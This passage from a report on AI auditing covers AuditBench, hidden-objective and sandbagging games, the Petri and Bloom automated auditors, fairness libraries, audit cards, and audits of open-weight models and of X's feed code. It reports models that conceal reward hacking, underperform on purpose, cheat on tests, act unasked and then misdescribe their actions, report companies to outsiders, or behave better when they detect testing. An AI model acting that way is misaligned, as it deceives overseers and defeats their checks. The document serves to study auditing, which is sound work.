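Access still helped in some cases. For Qwen's denials of knowledge, the score rose from 0.63 with the reply alone to 0.87 with full access. But an auditor who gets activations from a closed model also needs labelled examples of the behaviour, and there won't be any for a kind of deception that nobody has anticipated.

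### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which one group planted a flaw in a model and other groups tried to find it without knowing what it was.

Researchers gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in training to get high scores. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered it. Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

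Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for interpreting the model's activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt in which an agent used an interpretability tool, came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model. An auditor with only query access could have run the same test, but would first have had to think of asking about bottled water.

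The game is good evidence that deep access can help find an unsuspected flaw. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access to demand, because the teams with more access could use both weights and training data. Only one team worked without them, and it might have failed for other reasons.

### AuditBench

AuditBench repeats the idea on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

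The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a looser standard than a real audit would use.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best results came from three black-box techniques, each with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts:

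- **Text completion (58.0%)**: the model continues a piece of raw text, outside the format of a conversation.
- **User sampling (53.2%)**: the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Prefilling (51.6%)**: the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there.

White-box tools did worse than these. On the easiest group of models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which alters activations to push the model towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

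One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. User sampling worked well on it, while none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it generated messages from fictional users at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the less resistant models.

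All three techniques count as black-box, but they require the developer to give auditors more access than the public product does. An ordinary chat window doesn't let an auditor remove the conversation format, have the model write the user's turn or start the model's reply. These results therefore don't support giving auditors only an ordinary account.

Useful evidence also did not always lead to a correct answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An interpretability tool picked up features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In other cases, the agent barely used its tools. When it had text completion without the helper, it didn't try text completion at all in two-thirds of attempts. More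 capable agents may use their access better, so the white-box results could be better with a stronger auditor than Haiku.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### When the model explains itself

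Some white-box tools may appear useful only because nobody has questioned the model well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling what the model would reveal. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that involved up to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explaining it, and others confidently gave a false rule.

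The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others, sometimes with the help of one tool. The researchers put a mathematical limit on how much a white-box tool can improve these predictions:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here A is the best accuracy possible with the listed information. D stands for the decisions already seen, V for the model's explanation and W for the tool's output. X is a new case and Y is the model's decision on it. The term I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve the prediction.

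The results fit this reasoning. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools, including the "logit lens", which translates activations partway through the model into likely words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were present.

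Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, warn that planting a flaw in a model can damage it in other ways, and that this damage can affect how well tools work. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method. The more general ability a model regained, the better the logit lens tended to become at revealing the rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the original comparison may have put that tool at a disadvantage.

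They also planted biases about gender, age or race in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. One bias made a model favour low doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but one made the agent worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best where the model's written reasoning showed the bias. An auditor of the hiring model would have the same advantage only if its written reasoning showed that it had marked someone down for being a woman.

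### Flaws built to escape detection

Auditors have done worse against flaws that someone designed to be hard to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests, while others were harmless but had odd habits that might cause false alarms. The auditors couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart, even when they were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Fine-tuning access was therefore better for measuring what a model could do than for proving that it had underperformed on purpose.

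*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box methods missed a secret loyalty planted in a model. Detection improved only modestly when the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to.

Nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, which could make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats as an open question whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that nobody planted. A developer's closed model may also differ in size and internals from the open models in these experiments.

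### Which demands for access the evidence supports

For audits of average outcomes, auditors should ask for more records or a higher query limit rather than the model's weights. A developer who calls such an audit independent but allows only 100 queries is withholding the access auditors need most.

If the auditor has reason to distrust the answers, more queries through the same channel may not help. The falsification experiment supports demands for some internal access, or for a way to run the model without going through the developer. It is also evidence against always limiting access to the last hidden layer, since the first layer added nearly as much. For the lie detectors, though, the last layer gave most of the benefit, so a developer could offer that layer first and require auditors to justify further access.

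AuditBench supports asking developers to let auditors use the raw model outside its chat format, which developers could often do without releasing weights or activations. The hidden-objective game supports asking for training data as well as weights when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. AuditBench doesn't show whether training data would have helped more than its other tools, because its agent had none.

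White-box access does not guarantee a successful audit, but its failures give developers little reason to refuse it, since black-box methods failed on many of the same problems.

Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective, so that developers and auditors can negotiate the combination. For instance, a developer that won't share activations might offer 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. The extra transcripts would have made up for the missing activations with Mistral but not with Qwen, and an auditor can't tell from the outside which kind of model it has. Working out how many transcripts would be enough for a closed model requires full access to it. The developer could run the experiment itself and publish the curves, or let an embedded evaluator do so.

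## Open-source audit tools

Auditors need software to turn access to a system into evidence, and much of that software is free. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and found that 77.9% were open-source, although they could count only tools that were publicly listed or advertised.

### What a public tool adds, and what it can't

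If the auditor of the hiring model publishes the script that calculated the impact ratio of 0.75, another auditor can run it on the same records and should get the same number. A critic can read the script and might discover, for example, that it dropped 60 applicants who left the gender question blank. A second employer can run the script on its own records, and readers can compare the two ratios because the same script produced both.

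With a proprietary tool, readers have to trust the vendor. In the survey by Ojewale and colleagues, 42.4% of the tools for explaining a model's decisions were proprietary, compared with 22.1% of tools overall. One auditor at a startup said they were "still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods".

The script can't obtain the employer's records, though. A civil society auditor told the same researchers, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". The script also can't make the employer act on the result or determine whether 0.8 is the right benchmark.

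Most of the software discussed here belongs to one of these families:

| Family | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness libraries (Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn) | Past decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, the correct decision | Arithmetic on the counts | Ratios and gaps between groups |
| Test frameworks (Inspect) | A set of tasks and a scoring rule | The software sends each task to a model and scores the reply | A score and a log of the answers |
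| Automated auditors (Petri, Bloom) | A scenario or a description of a behaviour, in plain English | One AI model converses with the model under test, and another scores the conversation | Transcripts with scores and written reasons |

### Fairness libraries

A fairness library does arithmetic that an auditor could do by hand, but for many groups and measures at once. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has 70 fairness metrics and 10 techniques for reducing bias, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025).

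For last year's 1,000 job applicants, its "disparate impact" metric is the same impact ratio of 0.75. The "demographic parity difference" in Fairlearn, a library from Microsoft, would be 0.10, the gap between the men's and women's selection rates. Fairlearn also calculates an "equalized odds difference", which compares the groups' selection rates separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. For the screen that invited 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, this difference would be zero, even though 50% of the men and only 32% of the women were invited. With 70 metrics to choose from, a company can probably find one that its model passes, so an auditor should name the metric before running the library.

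*seeBias* (2025) points out that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn don't directly test calibration, the basis of Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. An auditor who wanted to check that defence would have to write the test or find another tool.

*RISED* (2026) proposes a broader set of tests for medical decision tools and compares them with Fairlearn 0.13 on the same model. Fairlearn found a demographic parity difference of 0.086 and an equalized odds difference of 0.113. The model's AUROC differed by 0.031 between racial groups. RISED's own test found a larger gap, 0.059, because it also compared groups by sex, age and insurance. The result therefore depended on which groups the test compared, as it did in Amsterdam. Fairlearn also doesn't test how many decisions would change if the cut-off moved slightly, which an auditor of the hiring model would want to know.

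Accounts conflict on how widely people use these libraries. In the 2022 survey of auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360. *Bita* (2025) describes adoption of fairness-testing tools as limited and attributes this to broken dependencies, thin documentation and the assumption that users are machine-learning experts. Both accounts could be right, since *Bita* covers many specialised tools and the survey's examples were well known.

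### Inspect and Petri

Inspect is a general framework for testing language models and comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder. The auditor starts a test with one command and opens the log with another. To run the same test on a different company's model, the auditor changes the model's name in the command. With Inspect, auditors don't have to rebuild the same software for every test, and a second auditor can use the log to check whether the scores were fair.

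Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditor built on Inspect, in October 2025 and a second version in January 2026. In May it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3 came out at the same time. Version 3.0.9, which was out by the end of that month, requires Inspect 0.3.211 or later. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with a team at the AI Security Institute. The Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

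### A Petri run, step by step

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with a scenario about a user in the early stages of a manic episode.

1. **The scenario.** A researcher writes a short "seed instruction". This one tells the auditor model to play someone who is becoming manic without realising it, and to find out whether the target will support irrational or destructive plans.
2. **The set-up.** The auditor model plans the conversation, writes the target's standing instructions and sends a first message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants help emptying a savings account and driving to Nevada that night. The auditor can also give the target pretend tools and make up their results, so no real code runs.
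3. **The conversation.** The target replies and the auditor writes the next message, for up to 30 turns by default. The target has no access to the seed instruction or the auditor's plan.
4. **Rollback.** If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again, perhaps leaving out the savings and asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
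5. **Scoring.** A judge model gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10 on each chosen dimension and cites numbered messages as evidence. In the example it gives 6 for unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being in a test. It also scores the audit itself, including whether the scenario was plausible and whether the auditor carried it out properly.
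6. **Human review.** A person reads the transcripts that matter and decides whether the scores are fair.

The example shows why the last step is necessary. The judge gave a 6 because the target helped after the auditor softened its request, despite warning signs in the user's original message. But if the rollback removed those warning signs, they were not in the target's context on that branch, and the target did nothing wrong by helping someone plan a road trip. A reviewer has to check what was in the target's context when it answered.

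Petri's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. A full run takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model providers' fees. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Petri can prefill the target model's reply, one of the most successful techniques in AuditBench, but this option is off by default because many frontier models no longer allow it.

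Private material can make audits with Petri, the public tool, more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They then compared Petri transcripts with transcripts of real use and measured how often the Petri transcript passed as the real one. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable, but the target model cheated on its tasks about as often as before. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs, goes further by running the target inside the actual software that customers use. Outsiders can do this only with software they can obtain.

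### What the automated auditors have found

For Petri's launch, Anthropic tested 14 frontier models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was in a test, which made the comparison less clear.

The transcripts were more revealing than the ranking because they showed behavior that an average score would hide. In one set of scenarios, the model being tested worked as an agent at a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing during routine tasks. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some tried even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suspects that familiar story patterns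 influenced the models more than the degree of harm did.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Each target went through 181 scenarios with two auditor models, and three judge models scored each transcript, which made 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 tended to take actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribe them when questioned. Developers have since replaced these models, but absolute scores still depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out a behaviour at all. An average of 0.1 for deception therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives people 10% of the time. Without further work, an auditor can use such scores to compare models but not to decide whether one is safe enough.

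Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. An AI agent reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and runs them with the system being tested. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the "elicitation rate", the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Suppose the hiring firm's tool includes a chatbot, and an auditor wants to know whether it goes along with recruiters' prejudices. Bloom could generate 100 conversations in which a recruiter hints at preferring men. If 12 of them score 7 or more, the elicitation rate is 12%. The rate with real recruiters could be much higher or lower, because the ones in the test are invented.

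*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to discover a behaviour and the Bloom tool to measure it. Petri 3 now includes Bloom. In tests on ten models with planted habits, Bloom distinguished nine from their normal versions. The tenth model's planted habit was self-promotion, which was just as common in the normal model.

The auditor model can substantially change the result. For one planted habit, most auditor models produced a gap of about six points between the altered model and the normal one, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the auditor model is bad at eliciting bad behavior.

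### Errors by the judge

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean the model and the humans ranked the transcripts identically. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes these two models made, which probably improved their results relative to the others.

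Correlation can miss consistent scoring errors. A judge that always scored two points too low could still rank transcripts almost perfectly, but it would give 6 to a case that deserved 8, and Bloom would not count that case. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked whether scores fell into the same low, medium or high band, and found the best agreement at the two ends. But 40 transcripts are too few to measure a rare error, because a judge that made no serious mistakes in 40 could still be making them about 7% of the time.

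Repeating the judgement doesn't solve this, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. When each judge scored the same 50 transcripts in five separate runs, the Claude models hardly ever changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a good deal.

People can check for the judge's errors by reading a sample of transcripts, including some that it rated harmless. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts. Someone who reads only those 50 will find its false alarms but none of the cases it missed. If the reader also reads a random 200 of the other 950 and finds two that should have been flagged, the judge has probably missed about ten in total, though the number could plausibly be over thirty.

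Anthropic tested its own audit on three models that it had trained to be saboteurs. The automated auditor alone exposed one of them. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the judge had scored highest for concerning behaviour, so the scores were still useful for choosing where to start.

### Leaked tests and conflicts of interest

Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include published tests. A model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability or restraint that the test is meant to measure. Anthropic gives this "contamination" as one reason why evaluations go out of date. It affects fixed sets of questions, and could affect Petri's seeds because they are public too, but the formula for an impact ratio works equally well when everyone knows it.

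One defence is to publish the software but keep some of the tests private, as SecureBio does with its biology tasks. Outsiders then can't check whether the private tests are any good, so the evaluator could release each set after retiring it. Bloom instead generates new scenarios for each run. Two runs are therefore never quite the same, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the configuration file with the result so that others can at least repeat the procedure. New scenarios won't help much if a developer trains its model on scenarios generated by the same procedure.

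Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and more realistic scenarios reduce this problem without removing it.

Anthropic also wrote the scenarios and scoring dimensions on which its own model came first. There is no sign that it rigged them, and anyone can read the code, but a developer tends to test for problems it has already thought about and has probably worked on in training. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would regard the tool's results as neutral, and an independent maintainer can now refuse changes that would favour one company. But Anthropic still wrote the older scenarios, and the sample command in the Meridian Labs documentation uses Claude models as both auditor and judge. Some models favour themselves when choosing between options, so an audit of a Claude model should include judges from other companies, as the Petri 2.0 comparison did.

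### Which parts of an audit had tools

Fairness libraries and automated auditors mostly help with one part of an audit, examining how a system behaves. To find out what auditors had for the rest, Ojewale and colleagues collected tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by stage:

| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
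| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting controlled access to company data and models | 12 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS |
| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

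These figures come from the paper's text, and its table gives slightly higher figures for most stages. They add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. The search was in English and found mainly Western tools.

Of the 184 standards tools, 75 were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% included any code or data. Practitioners still wanted guidance that was specific enough to apply and covered more than fairness.

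Auditors also spent much of their time on work for which the researchers found no tools, such as cleaning data and working out what the columns in a database meant. One government auditor said this was 90% of the job. Journalists described building and constantly repairing programs that collect data from websites. Companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access, which made auditors wary of what those tools left out.

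Some of the gaps have narrowed since. Automated auditors can now find unreported behaviour, which helps with discovering harms, but only those that appear in a simulated conversation. Kim and colleagues have published materials for examining how an organisation built and runs a system, including a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric for rating their practices and a template for the final report. Engineers have also built software for auditing closed models remotely. There is much less sign of progress on tools for campaigning, and software cannot give auditors the power to demand records.

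### Audit cards

A reader who sees that a model "passed Petri" doesn't know which version the auditor ran, which models served as auditor and judge, whether anyone read the transcripts, or who paid. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for such details. An audit card covers six features, and the auditor of the hiring model might fill it in like this:

| Feature | Possible entry |
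|---|---|
| Who did the audit | Two statisticians and an employment lawyer, who have audited five other hiring tools |
| What they examined | Version 3 of the model with a cut-off of 70, at one employer; the result expires if either changes |
| How they examined it | Selection rates for men and women, compared with the four-fifths rule |
| Access and resources | Last year's 1,000 application records and 5,000 test queries over three weeks; no weights or training data |
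| Integrity | The employer chose the auditors and paid them a fixed fee |
| Review and communication | An outside statistician checked the calculations; readers can report errors by email |

Throughout the card, the auditor also has to justify its choices, state its assumptions and admit limitations. Here it would have to explain why it used the four-fifths rule and disclose that, with 1,000 applicants, the results have a wide margin of error.

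Staufer and colleagues compared this format with 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, produced by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. The reports usually described what the evaluators tested and how. Only seven specified the evaluators' access and resources. Three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. None stated what would make its results out of date. The study scored only what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score could still describe excellent tests.

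Laws and company policies gave evaluators little reason to disclose more. Of 21 governance frameworks examined, eight called for information about the integrity of the process and two for information about access and resources.

Filling in a card takes time, which is a burden for a small evaluator with a week to test a model. Staufer and colleagues would allow auditors to redact confidential entries, and they accept that readers can't easily verify a card's contents. An auditor could omit a consulting contract from its card as easily as from a report. But if the card has a specific entry for payments, a journalist or regulator at least has a definite statement to check.

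## Auditing systems whose weights, code or data are public

The audit card for the hiring model had to record that its auditors saw no weights or training data. They could have seen both if the system had been public. But companies call a system "open" after publishing anything from one file of weights to a full record of how they built it, so an auditor has to find out which parts are public.

### The parts of an open release

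| Part | What an auditor can do with it | Example for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the exact model, read its activations, train it further | Score a million altered CVs without the firm's help |
| Training data | Search for personal data, leaked test questions and missing groups | Count how many past decisions one recruiter made |
| Training code | See how the developer filtered the data and what training rewarded | Find a filter that dropped CVs with career breaks |
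| Inference code, which runs the finished model | Follow an input through to the output | Check how the software turns a CV into numbers |
| Documentation | Learn what the developer says it did, then test it | Repeat the bias test that the firm describes |
| Licence | Find out whether outsiders may test, modify and publish | Notice a ban on publishing test results |

Most well-known open models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights, usually with code to run them, but not the training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts them with models such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, which also publishes the data and training code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company releases much, but not all, of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes Apertus, a fully open national model from Switzerland, for which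 a public consortium released the weights, data and training code.

Public training data helps an auditor who suspects that a model did well on a test because it had seen the answers. The auditor can search the training data of OLMo or Apertus for the test questions. If only the weights are public, the auditor has to rely on indirect signs, such as the gap SecureBio looks for between scores on public and private questions.

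The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer doesn't always have to release the data itself.

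The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons for this exception: people who modify a trained model don't necessarily need the original data, and a strict rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law often prevents developers from sharing records. Developers must still share whatever data they legally can and describe the rest in detail.

Some free-software developers reply that nobody can properly study or trust a model without its data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, objects to the "one size fits all" approach and would prefer a spectrum of openness, according to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*.

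For auditing, the critics have the stronger case. An auditor might learn from a description that the hiring model was trained on ten years of decisions at 40 employers, but would need the records to find that one recruiter made a third of them. A hospital could let an auditor examine its patients' files under supervision instead of publishing them, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

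Few models meet even OSI's more lenient standard. Its volunteers found that OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the training data information that OSI requires.

### Testing a model without its developer

An auditor who has downloaded a model's weights can read its activations, fine-tune it, remove its refusals, and keep the same version for someone else to check. The auditor also avoids the problems of testing a closed model, whose developer can see the auditor's questions, limit their number, close the account or replace the model halfway through.

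The main limit on auditing open-weight models is the cost of hardware. Mozilla compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The best model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top-scoring model, and the best that runs on one server scores 10 points below. Large institutions can therefore audit models that a journalist can't afford to run.

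One such institution is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated about three weeks after Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service at all. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had published. It then compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models:

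| Test | Are the questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's flaws) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

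Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked questions may have raised its scores on some public tests, but they can't fully explain the gap, because it also trailed well behind on ExploitBench, which is public.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop attack code step by step. CAISI also tried 31 public methods of hijacking an AI agent through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked.

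CAISI could have run all of these tests on a closed model. It didn't test a version with the refusals removed, although anyone with the weights can make one. CAISI acknowledges that its results therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. An auditor that wanted to know the worst case should have used its access to the weights to test such a version.

CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, reported the commerce secretary's announcement that "American AI dominates". Open weights offer some protection against a biased auditor, since sceptics in any country can download the same model and repeat the public tests, though not PortBench.

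In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published their first results a few days before the weights were due to be released. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded companies.

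### How much of the frontier is open

By early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

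How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on what the tests measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January, while CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Private tests may explain some of the disagreement, since *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

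All these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so auditors who rely on open weights could lag the real frontier by more than these figures.

Audits of open-weight models can cover more of what people use. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, and its customers aren't typical, since most people use a chatbot directly from its developer.

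An audit of an open model can't replace an audit of a closed one, even when the open model has caught up in ability. Two equally able models can differ in what they refuse to do or whom they treat unfairly.

### What published code leaves out

Published weights don't show how a company uses a model, and a company offering the model as a service may not be running those weights. Vadlamani and colleagues list several kinds of audit that need evidence from the deployed system, including audits of data pipelines and logs, of how people act on the model's output, and of the system's effects on society.

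The social network X illustrates the problem. It has published much of the code that chooses posts for users' "For You" feeds. In 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, said the release would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show people.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested that promise on the version of the code X published in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the feed and traced each decision back to its source, ignoring code the feed no longer used. In 13 places they could trace no further because they reached something X hadn't released, such as a model, a list or a setting.

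One of these gaps hides what the feed rewards. For each post, a ranking model predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

X published the names of 30 weights, but each has a default value of 0.0, so every post would score zero with the published values. The company sets the real values elsewhere.

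The missing weights can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. In 2023, documents published alongside the code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With those weights, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.86 to A's 0.37. An auditor who doesn't know the current weights can't tell whether the feed favours posts that people like or posts that they argue about.

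The code still taught the researchers a good deal:

- **Old posts.** The main ranking system drops anything more than 48 hours old. X wrote this limit into the code, so outsiders can read it directly.
- **Paid badges.** In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue badge, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 feed no longer does this. The badge is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect.
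- **Political labels.** X's language model, Grok, can label posts as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the researchers found nothing to contradict it. But the system can also record how many posts of each kind a user saw, and they couldn't tell whether X had switched this on or what it did with the records.

They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer used. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use might have reported these as undisclosed settings in the live system.

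X published a rewritten system in January 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X withheld the weights for likes, replies and other interactions "for security reasons". This is a reasonable concern, because spammers could use exact weights to design posts that spread. The release also left out the trained model, so outsiders couldn't run the system. In May, X (2026) added a version of the pipeline that people can run from start to finish, which partly solves this problem.

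Running the published pipeline still wouldn't show which posts X's users received. An auditor would need the live settings and logs for that, and perhaps records from users. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers use the 13 gaps as a list of what to request under the EU's Digital Services Act. This may be the most useful result of their audit, since researchers can ask for a missing setting once they know its name.

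### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

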